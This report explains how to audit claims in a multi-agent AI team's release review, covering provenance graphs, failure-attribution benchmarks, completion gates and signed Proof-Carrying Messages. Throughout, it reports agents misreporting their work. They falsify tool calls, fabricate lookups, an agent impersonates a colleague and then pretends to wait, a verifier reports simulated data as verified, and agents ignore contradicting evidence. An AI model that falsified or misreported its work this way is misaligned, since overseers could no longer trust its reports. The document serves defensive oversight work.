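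A reviewer can rely on the trace records much more than on the links, because a model chose the links and may have chosen wrongly. A *supports* link is an unverified claim until someone reads both of the items it connects. Kim, Miao and Liu therefore call the graph an aid to auditing, and their interface lets the reviewer open the original records under each node.

Their evaluation consists of two case studies. In one, an agent analyzed hourly air-quality data. Its first script crashed because an optional software component was missing. The graph connected the crash to the repair, the successful rerun, and the tables and plot that supported the reported daily pattern. In the other, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests, and the agent then checked how the library handles missing nodes and added a safeguard with its own test.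 The agent's final message reported one passing run, but the graph showed which test had covered which behavior.

The case studies illustrate what a reviewer can see. They don't show how many links were correct, whether the same session would produce the same graph twice, or whether reviewers find more errors with the graph than with a plain log. Each follows a single agent's session, so for a team the program would have to join several transcripts and a message log.

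### A graph for the secrets claim

Suppose someone built such a graph for the release review. The part behind the secrets statement might look like this, using LEDGER's types of link:

| From | Link | To |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The second reader's search | uses | Files 51 to 100 |
| The second reader's search | produces | A list of logging instructions |
| The list | supports | The message "I found no secrets in the files I searched" |
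| The message | supports | The report's statement "The service writes no secrets to its logs" |
| The release version of the code | checked by | The tester's run of 412 tests |
| The list and the message | checked by | (no link) |

The claim is traceable because an unbroken path leads from the report to the list. But no *checked by* link leads from the list or the message to any validation step, so the graph doesn't show that anyone verified the finding. A reader could easily miss this in a plain log, because a successful test run shortly before the report looks like a check on everything in it. In the graph, the test run is linked to the code, and the release manager can ask whether any of the 412 tests checks what the service logs.

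She can also see that no path connects the claim to files 1 to 50, which makes the second *supports* link doubtful. A program could detect that the *checked by* link is missing, but someone has to compare the two sentences to notice that one is broader than the other.

The model that built the graph may have overlooked a check, so she should search the records for one before concluding that there was none. If there was none, she can run the made-up password test herself and add the result to the graph.

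LEDGER has no link type for contradiction. If the tester warned the lead about file 73, the warning would appear as a node, but at best it would be linked to the report as something that informed it. A reader who followed only the *supports* links would miss the warning.

### What a log can and cannot record

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, defines nine relations, including contradiction, that can make up an item's provenance (where it came from and what shaped it). These relations fall into four families, which differ in how someone could establish them.

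| Family | Relations | How to establish them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Semantic support | supports, contradicts, invalidates | Read both items and compare them. Invalidation also depends on dates and on which source has authority. |
| Content derivation | derives | Judge whether one text is a reworked version of the other. |
| Causal dependence | triggers, depends on | Usually, change or remove the earlier item and run the later steps again. |
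| Procedural dependence | uses, generates, updates | Read the log, although updates may require some inference. |

A more detailed log helps mainly with the last family. Logging can't establish that a configuration file supports a sentence, however detailed the log is. Wang and colleagues advise that a system that must be auditable keep an ordinary step-by-step log and spend the remaining budget on the ability to rerun steps and on agreed rules for judging support. The agent's stated reasoning is no substitute, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use.

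Rerunning a team's work can show how much a message mattered. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) return a team to the moment before a message, substitute a different message, and let the other agents finish. They tested this on a pair of small models, one writing a plan and the other a solution. A ranking of alternative messages based on four reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16. That is close to the best one could expect, because two separate 16-rerun rankings correlated at only 0.73. A model trained to predict each message's value without any reruns reached a correlation of 0.29.

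The method works only if the record contains everything that affects the later steps, or if random parts can be drawn again. If the payment service's database has changed since the review, a rerun might differ for that reason alone. A large effect is also not evidence that the message was true.

Few of the 71 works that Wang and colleagues surveyed deal specifically with provenance across agents. They say future records should show which agent introduced a claim, which message carried it, and which agents verified it or merely reused it. They also found that items in agents' long-term memory often have no record of their source or of whether they are still valid. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through tool results, memory and claims to the final answer and any repair. Few systems protect their records against later editing. Wang and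 colleagues found their material by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some that fill these gaps.

Such a benchmark would be hard to build. A record doesn't show what it omits, so measuring its completeness requires a second, fuller record of the same run. Two careful people may also draw different graphs of the same run, for instance because they disagree about whether a file counts as a dependency if an agent opened it but didn't need it.

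### From a failure back to the step that caused it

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent caused a result already known to be wrong, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When, built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best automatic method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the step was right in 14.2%. Finding the agent is easier because an agent usually takes several steps, and choosing any of them identifies the right agent.

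*DeFA* (2026) reports results for a judge that reads the log one step at a time, a method from the original study. Depending on the model, the judge found the exact step of the error in 22.3% to 27.2% of the 184 logs and the right agent in 41.3% to 46.7%. These figures may not be averaged in the same way as the 2025 ones. The judge came within three steps of the error in about 60% of logs, but this is often less useful than it sounds, because many of the logs have only about ten steps and a seven-step window covers most of the run.

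Specialized methods can do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads and reports the highest step accuracy among the methods it compared, on both parts of Who&When. But every method in the comparison was much worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the responsible agent. Papers use different models and group the logs differently, so it is hard to name one best result for 2026. According to *CoLFA* (2026), methods that investigate several suspicious steps use more tokens than a single reading, for relatively small gains.

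High scores on newer benchmarks should also be interpreted carefully. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, which researchers made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the cases where the result became wrong. This method labels the cause of each failure reliably, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that two trained classifiers were about 46 percentage points more accurate on inserted failures than on natural ones in another collection. One of them beat the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro only when inserted failures made up more than 63% of the test.

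Letting the judge run code and tests, as well as read, can help. *Verifying the Verifiers* let models do this while deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault or came from a defective task. The best configuration, using GPT-5.2 Codex, came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Running code did not help every model, and weaker ones tended to blame the task and make plausible excuses for the agent. Deciding between the agent and the task is also easier than finding which of 50 steps went wrong.

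The release manager can treat an automatic attribution as a suggestion about where to start reading, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that the second reader, rather than the lead, made the mistake.

### Where errors enter

In a recorded run from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The cause is near the start of the run and cannot be inferred from the agent's last message.

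Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this run to introduce a study of 95 other failures, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. Half of these faults occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault came before the step that people had marked as decisive, often because that step acted on a mistake already present in a plan or list of facts. Of all the faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never happened.

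In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the team made a new plan that still relied on the false belief.

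These figures come only from failed runs. If an agent had noticed the contradiction and corrected the error, the run might well have succeeded and been left out of the sample. So the figures don't measure how often agents ignore contradictory evidence in general. But an auditor of a failed run still has good reason to search the record for such evidence.

The researchers also assessed which controls could have both observed the fault and acted on the part of the system it affected. An independent judge that reads the evidence the worker didn't use could have done so in 74% of runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%. Checking beliefs against the environment before acting could have done so in 43%, and recording the source of every stored fact in 38%. Source records were the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control, mainly because a rule against storing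 unsourced claims would have stopped fabrications. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, since in most of the others the agent would have followed the same bad plan again.

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls, so the percentages estimate the share of failures the controls could apply to, not the share they would prevent. A Claude model did the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have no comparison with human annotators beyond the existing Who&When labels.

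A text search, which doesn't depend on the annotation, showed that 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs ended when a content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Yet in 21 of those 25, the benchmark labels an agent other than the lead as responsible for the failure. Attribution methods are therefore scored as correct for naming an agent in runs where the software supplied the answer. Anyone tracing a claim should consider that no agent on the team may have written it.

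### How a false entry spreads, and how to recall it

An early error does more damage once other agents build on it. Suppose the second reader writes in the team's shared notes that the logging library masks all credentials, which is true only under a setting the service doesn't use. The first reader relies on the note and skips the logging instructions in its own 50 files. The tester also relies on it and drops a planned search for a made-up password. All three teammates then seem satisfied to the lead, although their agreement depends on a single note.

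*From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes repeating a claim from adopting it as a premise. The tester relied on the note but never repeated it, so searching the message log for the note's wording would not reveal that reliance. Repetition also does harm. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that GPT-5's error rate on factual questions rose from 17.6% to 41.6% under the influence of a group. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that false claims got into a shared store whether the rule for admitting them relied on agreement, consistency or the authority of the source.

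If the team recorded what each claim depends on, someone who finds the error can work out which later claims to recheck. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) gives a rule that can be written as:

*S* = every artifact that descends from *C* or *D*

Here *C* is the set of sources that have changed, *D* is the set of checks that failed during earlier revisions, and *S* is what needs rechecking. In the example, *C* contains the note about masking. The note's descendants are the first reader's finding, the tester's revised plan and the lead's statement about secrets. The statement that 412 tests passed doesn't depend on the note, so it doesn't need rechecking. *D* keeps unfinished repairs in *S*. If a summary failed its recheck after an earlier correction to the file list, it stays in *S* even though the file list hasn't changed again.

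In 1979, Jon Doyle described an early version of this idea, a "truth maintenance system", which stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew a belief when its reasons failed, unless it had another sound reason. Likewise, a claim in *S* isn't necessarily false. If the first reader had also run the service and searched its logs, its finding might still hold without the note. The false entry should stay in the record, marked as withdrawn, because someone may later need to know what the team believed when it made a decision. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the idea to agent memory, follows this principle.

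Obtaining the dependencies is the difficult part. PACMI's tests use annotated dependencies. A harness can record what each agent read, but according to *MemShift* (2026), such a list only approximates what a result depends on, since an agent may open ten files and rely on one. *TRACE* (2026) tries to infer the real dependencies with a model that first proposes many possible conflicts and then examines each one. For example, a travel plan may become invalid if the destination changes, but not because of a later conversation about trains. TRACE can still miss a dependency. For a release decision, the full list of what an agent read is probably the safer starting point, because an unnecessary recheck takes a few minutes, while missing a necessary one can leave a false claim in the report.

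### Auditing a report with limited time

Suppose the team's full report contains 60 claims and the release manager has time to examine about 15 closely. Assuming the records are genuine, she could take the steps below. Their order draws on the findings above, but none of those studies tested the full sequence.

1. **Separate the claims.** She splits any sentence that mixes kinds of claim, such as an action claim and a world claim.
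2. **Mark the claims that could change her decision.** A false statement about secrets would stop the release. A wrong count of comment lines would not.
3. **Let programs check what they can.** A script can compare the claimed files and line ranges with the transcripts, look for quoted passages in their sources, and compare the version tested with the version due for release. These checks can cover all 60 claims, so they don't use up her 15.
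4. **Trace each important claim to its first appearance.** Copies don't count as separate evidence. If five claims rest on the same note, she checks the note first.
5. **Look for gaps in the path.** She looks for a missing source, a source that nobody opened, a finding that nobody checked, or a conclusion broader than its evidence. Important claims with such gaps get most of her time.
6. **Search for evidence against the claim.** She looks through messages and tool results for objections, failed commands and unexpected output, including in the work of teammates that the report doesn't cite. For the secrets claim, she also tests the running service.
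7. **Check a random sample of the rest.** Otherwise she learns nothing about the claims that looked unimportant or well documented.
8. **Follow any error forward.** If a claim is false, she rechecks what depends on it, then looks at other claims that the same agent made in the same way.
9. **Record the result for each claim.** She notes whether it passed, failed or remains unchecked, and what the check consisted of.

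A random sample is likely to reveal widespread errors but can miss rare ones. If she checks 10 of the 60 claims at random and 15 of the 60 are false, she has only a 4% chance of finding no errors. If 6 are false, the chance is 32%, and it is still about 8% if she checks 20. Ten checks without an error therefore don't show that the other 50 claims are true, and she should leave those marked as unchecked. If an error in one of them would stop the release, she has to check that claim, get someone else to check it, or delay the release.

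## Who writes the record, and what makes it trustworthy?

The release manager's audit assumes that the records are genuine, and how safe that assumption is depends largely on who wrote them. The sentence "All 412 tests passed" could come from the tester's message, from the harness that ran the tester's commands, or from a build server that no agent can change. The release manager has much better reason to believe it if it comes from the build server.

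### From an agent's word to a person's approval

An agent's own statements are the weakest kind of record. They include its messages, task statuses and the citations it supplies, and they establish only that the agent wrote them.

A tool result in the transcript is stronger evidence because it comes from the harness. However, the harness often runs on the same computer and under the same user account as the agent's commands, so a reader has to trust that nothing on that computer altered the transcript. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that some agents' transcripts contained falsified tool calls.

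A separate service can produce a better record if it does the work itself and stores the result where the agents can't change it. The tester can ask a build server to run the suite, but the server records how many tests passed.

A named person's approval is the best evidence that an action was permitted, provided that the system confirms who she is and stores exactly what she approved. It is not evidence of anything else. For example, if a release manager approves a release because she believes the tests passed, her approval doesn't make it more likely that they did.

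| Who produced the record | The team read all 100 files. | The test suite passed. | The service writes no secrets to its logs. | The lead approved the plan. |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The agent | Proves nothing. | Proves nothing. | Proves nothing. | The lead's own message can be the approval. A teammate's account of it proves nothing. |
| The agent's harness | Proves which lines reached the agents, if the transcripts are intact. | Proves the result of the command it shows, on the same condition. | Can't prove it. | Shows whether the lead replied or the software approved the plan automatically. |
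| A separate service | Proves which lines it sent, if the agents read the files through it. | Proves the result for the command and code version it recorded. | Can't prove it, but a test that finds a secret would refute it. | Proves who sent the approval, if messages pass through it. |
| A named person | Proves nothing. | Proves nothing. | Proves nothing. | Doesn't prove it, but she can give permission that the lead can't. |

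None of these records can prove the statement about secrets. The best evidence for it would be a separate service's account of a thorough search and test.

### Completion gates

Agents in Claude Code set their own task statuses, so a user may want to add a completion gate, an automatic check that must pass before a task is marked complete. The gate uses a hook, an action that the user defines and the software runs automatically at a certain point. The TaskCompleted hook runs when an agent is about to mark a task complete. According to Anthropic, if the hook's command returns the number 2 when it finishes (exit code 2), the software refuses the change and sends the agent feedback.

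For the tester's task, the hook could run a script that fetches the release version, runs the suite, and returns 2 unless all 412 tests ran and passed. The tester could then not complete the task just by declaring it finished. The task for combining the findings depends on the test run, so it would stay blocked too.

Passing a gate proves only what its check tests. For the secrets task, the script could run the made-up password test. If none of the errors it triggers reaches the faulty code in file 73, the second reader can complete the task even though the service still prints its database password. An accurate description of the completed task would be "the script found no made-up password after triggering these 30 errors".

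The status also doesn't show whether a task was checked, since tasks that never had a gate are marked "completed" just like those that passed one. The script should therefore save the command, the code version and the output somewhere the agents can't write. The agents shouldn't be able to change the script either. Anthropic also offers a hook that can log or block changes to settings files during a session, which helps because the settings determine which gates run.

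On most events, Claude Code lets the action go ahead if a hook's script crashes with an exit code other than 2, so a broken gate may look the same as one that has approved the action. Before relying on a gate, the release manager should try it with a test she knows will fail, and then see what happens when the script itself breaks.

A hook can run a script, prompt a language model, or start a subagent, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. A model or subagent can judge things a script can't, such as whether a cited file supports a sentence, but it can also approve bad work, as TeamBench's verifiers often did.

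Two other hooks can help with problems that TaskCompleted misses. TaskCreated can reject a new task, such as one covering 50 files, so that the lead has to split it into smaller tasks whose statuses are more informative. TeammateIdle can keep a teammate working when it is about to stop, which matters for teams on newer models because those models have no task tools by default, and therefore no tasks to complete.

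None of these hooks controls what the lead writes, so the lead can still report that the tests passed while the gate keeps the tester's task open.

### A check written for each subtask

A gate needs a different check for each kind of task, and someone has to write them. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give this job to the agent that plans the work. Their system, VeriMAP, works as follows:

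1. The planner divides a problem into subtasks and records which ones depend on which. For each subtask, it specifies the names and format of the results and writes a set of checks.
2. Another agent, the executor, does the subtask. It sees its instructions and the earlier results it needs, but not the original problem.
3. A verifier applies the checks. Some are short Python programs, and others are written instructions that a language model applies to the result. The subtask passes only if every check passes.
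4. If a check fails, the executor tries again with the error message or explanation, up to three attempts by default. After that, the planner makes a new plan, and the system gives up after five rounds.

The planner writes each check before the result exists, so the executor can't influence what counts as success. The planner also has information about what later subtasks need, which a verifier given only one result lacks.

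In one example, the task is to determine whether some value of *x* is never a solution of (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever *a* is. The executor solved for *a*, got a fraction with a zero denominator at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and proposed both values. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, so 2 is correct. Substituting −2 gives 0 = 0, so −2 is always a solution and the executor was wrong to include it. A general verifier accepted the mistake. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to a later subtask and attached a Python check of the variables left after substitution. That check failed, and the executor corrected its answer.

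Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a similar team whose verifier judged by the subtask's instructions alone. Both teams used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o mini for the other roles. VeriMAP was more accurate on all five benchmarks, by about 12 percentage points on both BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) and Olympiads (competition mathematics). But on Olympiads it scored only 0.4 points higher than a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools (41.2% versus 40.8%).

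They also measured how often the checks were wrong:

| Benchmark | Wrong work passed, general verifier | Wrong work passed, VeriMAP | Right work failed, general verifier | Right work failed, VeriMAP |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 18.8% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.6% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
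| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.8% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads | 65.4% | 55.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

These figures appear to be shares of all problems, not of the wrong or right answers. BigCodeBench-Hard has 74 test problems, so VeriMAP's checks passed incorrect work on 17 and failed correct work on 16. The general verifier passed incorrect work on 53, every problem its team got wrong.

Python checks made the biggest difference on the programming benchmarks, where they caught far more bad work but also rejected more good work. On MultiHopRAG, where nearly all the checks were written instructions for a model, VeriMAP passed slightly more wrong work than the general verifier did. With OpenAI's o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP was also 10 to 14 points less accurate there than the general-verifier team.

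A passed check can mean little on hard problems. If the accuracy and error rates for Olympiads describe the same runs, VeriMAP would pass about 554 wrong answers and 402 right ones out of 1,000 problems, so 58% of the answers that passed every check would be wrong. The equivalent figure for GSM8K is about 6%. A planner that can't solve a problem probably can't write a check that recognizes a correct solution.

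A lead could use the same method in the release review. It could write a check when it creates each task, and a TaskCompleted hook could run the check. The release manager should read the checks for the most important tasks herself, since the agent that wrote them may have misunderstood what she needs.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

A gate protects one entry in a task list. Claims in messages need another form of protection, because a teammate that receives "the tests passed" usually can't see the test run. A signature wouldn't help much, because it would prove that the tester wrote the message but not that the tester was honest and accurate.

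Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages, in which the sender attaches records that it could not have written. It depends on a separate service, the signer, which holds the signing keys and keeps a log that agents can't edit. If the release team used the protocol, the tester's claim would reach the lead in these steps:

1. The tester asks to run the test suite. The signer decides whether to allow the call and records its decision.
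2. A separate program, the executor, runs the suite and reports the result to the signer over its own connection. The signer marks the result as coming from the executor. If the tester had run the suite and reported the result itself, the signer would have marked it as the agent's own report.
3. The tester writes a message claiming that the suite passed. It attaches the records of the decision and the result, with a proof that each one is in the log.
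4. The signer confirms that the message comes from the tester's own session, adds the time and a number that can be used only once, and signs the whole message. It does not check the claim.
5. A program on the lead's side checks the signature, the proofs and the records. It already has the signer's public key, so it doesn't need to contact anyone.

The program gives each claim one of three results. A claim is *proven* if a record from someone other than the agent confirms it. It is *unproven* if it has no evidence, if the only evidence is the agent's own report, or if the program can't tell whether a record matches the claim. It is *failed* if the claim is malformed, the proof is invalid, or the attached records don't support it. The lead's software must reject a message with a failed claim. It can accept a message with an unproven claim, but must treat that claim as the sender's unverified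 report.

Separating "unproven" from "failed" keeps a missing record from making an honest agent look dishonest. The tester's claim may be true even if it ran the suite itself, but the lead would know that no other party had recorded the result.

### A proof of 640 bytes

The lead has to be able to check one record in the log without downloading the others, so Ghosh uses a Merkle tree, which also protects the public logs of website certificates. The tree is built from hashes, short fingerprints of data. The SHA-256 hashes used here are always 32 bytes long, and changing even one character of a record changes its hash.

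Suppose the log has eight records. The signer hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root hash. It signs a checkpoint that contains the root hash and the number of records. To prove that record 6 is in the log, the tester sends the hash of record 5, the combined hash of records 7 and 8, and the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The lead's program hashes record 6, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and compares the outcome with the root hash in the checkpoint. If anyone has altered record 6, the hashes won't match.

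This is called an inclusion proof. For a log with *n* records, it needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. One million records need 20, because 2¹⁹ is only 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Sending the hashes of all one million records would take 32 megabytes. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to each proof. A complete message is larger than the proof alone because it also contains the records and the checkpoint. In Ghosh's tests, a message with one claim had a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, depending on the type of claim.

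The tree also makes the log append-only in practice. If the signer changed or removed an old record, the root hash would no longer be consistent with earlier checkpoints, and anyone who had kept one could detect the change. Outside parties called witnesses can routinely check for such changes, signing a checkpoint only if it is consistent with all the earlier ones they have seen.

### Which claims the protocol can prove

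The first version of the protocol has only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that an agent reached a certain internet host, and that it wrote a certain file. It can therefore prove only one of the four statements in the release report, the one about the tests, and the proof shows only that a particular command succeeded. Ghosh requires the receiver to keep a list of test commands it accepts, because a successful command doesn't guarantee that the important tests ran.

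The protocol has no claim type for reading a file. It also can't prove that the service writes no secrets, or that anything else didn't happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. Nor does it accept the lead's approval, since it accepts approvals only from people the signer has been set up to recognize.

An agent chooses the names of its own tool calls, so a record that a person approved a call with a reassuring name proves very little. The receiver's program therefore requires three linked records: the person's answer, the request they answered, and the signer's record of the action. The receiver can also require that the approval cover the exact request in the message.

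A person can also approve a *grant*, which gives an agent limited permission. In Ghosh's example, Alice lets an agent request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If she lets the agent pass the grant on, later versions can narrow the permission but not widen it, and the receiver checks every step. The release manager could use a grant to let the tester run the suite against a test database for one afternoon. A grant can last no more than 24 hours, partly because nobody can withdraw it early.

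### The test on 926 messages

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 were false. The evidence came from real events, including test suites that passed or failed, web requests, file writes and approvals. The true and false labels came from a record of what had happened, not from the program under test. Most of the false messages were deliberate alterations, such as an invented test run or evidence from another agent's session.

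The receiver's program rejected 626 of the false messages and marked 76 as unproven. It accepted the other 10, or 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). All 10 used outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a test suite's earlier pass, although the suite had failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that an agent had since overwritten.

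A receiver using plain A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712. A2A has no way to check what a message claims, so this result follows from its design, and comparisons with receivers that check something are more informative. A receiver that checked only the signature on the message accepted 643. Ghosh also modelled six existing protocols from their specifications, and these accepted between 504 and 712. A receiver that combined the checks of three of them still accepted 365.

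The 1.4% is a poor guide to how often the protocol would fail in use, because the figure depends on the mix of lies. Only 10 messages in Ghosh's analysis fall in the stale-evidence category, and the program accepted all of them. If half of a team's false claims relied on stale evidence, the program might accept that half. Stale evidence is also a common risk in software work.

Ghosh designed the protocol, the benchmark and the categories of lies, and wrote the signer software, so the test is not independent. He set four targets before the first run, though no public record confirms the date. The protocol missed two of them, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims with good evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims (97.4%). The other two claims involved requests that reached a website but got a "page not found" reply. The software recorded these requests as failures,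 so a true claim can fail the check.

The protocol met the other two targets. It classed all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report as unproven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on every message. But an earlier version had accepted 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh fixed three faults that the benchmark had revealed, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran it again. The final figures therefore partly measure how well the protocol handles problems he already knew about, and someone else's collection of false claims might reveal other faults.

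A receiver can reduce the risk from stale evidence by refusing any record older than the last change to the thing it describes. For a test result, the lead would compare the time of the test run with the time of the last edit to the code. For a file, the lead can hash its own copy and compare the result with the hash in the claim. Ghosh also plans to have the executor record which version of the code it tested, which would let the lead compare versions directly.

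The protocol relies heavily on the signer, because the receiver's program can confirm that the signer signed a record but not that the record was right. Anyone who obtained the signing key could create records that pass every check, so Ghosh recommends running the signer under a different user account, on a different computer or in a separately managed system. Witnesses partly protect the log, but they don't sign messages or grants. The executor needs protection too, because the signer relies on its reports. The protocol replaces trust in every agent on the team with trust in a few small programs, which people can inspect and isolate more easily than a language model.

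### Keeping the records, and noticing changes

Even a trustworthy record is useless if it has been deleted by the time someone needs to check it. Claude Code deletes the team directory at the end of a session, including the mailboxes and the file that lists each member's name and agent ID. It keeps the task list on the user's computer so that a resumed session can continue with it. According to Anthropic, the setting that controls how long Claude Code keeps transcripts also applies to the task list.

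A week after the review, the release manager could still see who owned each task if the retention period were longer than a week. But the file that links members' names to their agent IDs would be gone, and she might need it to find the right transcript. She should copy the team's directory before closing the session and set the retention period to cover the time in which a problem with the release might appear.

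A copy can change too. To detect this, she can compute a hash of each file and store the hashes in a system that the agents can't write to, such as the company's release records. If a file's hash later differs, the file has changed. The hash doesn't show what changed, and it can't detect changes made before she computed it. A log that a separate service writes during the work leaves much less time for such early changes.

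Wang and colleagues distinguish records that a system merely logs from those that are tamper-evident, meaning later changes can be detected, or attested, meaning another party vouches for them. The descriptions of the agent-recording systems they survey don't establish either protection. An unprotected log may be good enough for a developer debugging her own agents, but it is a problem when someone else operates the system, because the operator could edit, shorten or reorder the log. Wang and colleagues also warn that protecting a record from changes doesn't make it correct. If a model wrongly judged that a file supports a claim, a protected log will preserve the wrong judgment.

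Full records can also expose secrets. If the tester triggered the error in file 73, its transcript now contains the real database password, visible to everyone who can read the transcript. Deleting that line would remove the best evidence against the report's claim. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting only the structure of a record, meaning its entries, links and order, which might reveal a deletion without exposing the contents. Ghosh's signer stores a keyed hash of each tool call's inputs instead of the inputs themselves, so the sender can reveal only the inputs needed for a claim. In this case, it would be simpler for the release manager to have the password changed and keep the transcript intact.

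## What does the added structure cost, and when is it worth it?

If the release manager wants a task list, a message log and a second reader for the important findings, she has to accept some overhead. Attaching signed records to a message, as in Ghosh's protocol, would add only a few kilobytes. Most of the overhead is the tokens and time that agents use to divide the work, tell one another about it and combine the results. Some of this coordination makes claims easier to check, but much of it doesn't help a reader.

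### A token budget for the release review

Each member of a team has its own context window, so the team uses tokens to read the same instructions and project notes several times, and more tokens to write and read messages. A member whose task depends on unfinished work has to wait. Two members may edit the same file or do the same task, which wastes work. The lead has to merge the findings into one report, and a teammate that checks a finding has to read the evidence again.

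The table gives an invented budget for the release review. Both arrangements have one agent in charge and three helpers. The budget counts a text once when an agent writes it and once each time an agent opens it.

| Item | Assumption | One-shot delegation | Recorded team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting instructions | Each of four agents reads 10,000 tokens. | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Code and test output | The helpers read 200,000 tokens of code and 20,000 of test output. | 220,000 | 220,000 |
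| Reasoning and tool calls | Each of three helpers writes 10,000 tokens. | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Briefs | The agent in charge writes three briefs of 1,000 tokens, and the helpers read them. | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Merging | The helpers write three reports of 2,000 tokens. The agent in charge reads them and writes a final report of 3,000. | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Task list | Each of four agents reads a list of 1,500 tokens ten times. | 0 | 60,000 |
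| Messages | Members write 30 messages of 300 tokens, and one recipient reads each. | 0 | 18,000 |
| Duplicated work | Both readers read the same ten files by mistake. | 0 | 20,000 |
| Checking | The first reader reads 20 of the second reader's files and writes 5,000 tokens. | 0 | 45,000 |
| Total | | 311,000 | 454,000 |

On these assumptions, the team uses 143,000 more tokens than one-shot delegation, an increase of 46%, but only 45,000 of them go toward a check. With one-shot delegation, the main agent could get the same check by sending a fourth subagent to the same 20 files. That subagent would also need starting instructions, a brief and a report, so it would use about 61,000 tokens and bring the total to 372,000. The team's other 98,000 extra tokens go toward the task list, the messages, the chance to question a teammate and some wasted reading.

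The real totals would be much larger, because a model has to process its whole context again at every step. Providers usually charge less for recently processed text, but the volume is large. Suppose each of the 30 messages causes one extra step by a recipient with 60,000 tokens in its context. The messages contain only 9,000 tokens, but they would add 1.8 million tokens of rereading. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports about 10.5 million tokens of reread context per run when eight agents wrote a single Python function together.

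Waiting hardly shows up in a token budget if the waiting agent stays silent, but the release manager gets her report later.

### How messages grow with the size of the team

A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could exchange messages. Four members form 6 pairs and eight form 28, so doubling the team more than quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair talked equally often, large teams would spend most of their effort on messages.

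Destefanis and Aste tested how far this happens in 1,902 runs of Claude Code teams using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with two main tasks. In the shared-specification task, each agent knew part of what one function had to do, and the team had to combine the parts. In the chain task, each agent was responsible for one or more steps of a calculation and had to agree with its neighbours on what passed between them.

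On the shared-specification task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages. Between four and eight agents, the number of messages grew 2.5 times while the number of pairs grew 4.7 times. Many of the messages were first contacts between two agents, and many pairs exchanged few messages after that. In a longer chain with sixteen steps, eight agents sent 47.0 messages and sixteen sent 46.8, because the larger teams increasingly sent one message to everybody. Such a broadcast reduces only the writing, since the other fifteen agents still have to read it. The software also has to support broadcasts. In Claude Code's built-in system, every message has one recipient, so an agent would have to send fifteen messages to reach them all.

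Members with nothing to do can make the problem worse. The shared-specification task had only four parts, so four agents in a team of eight started without one. These four sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Naming one agent as coordinator didn't route messages through that agent or reliably improve the results.

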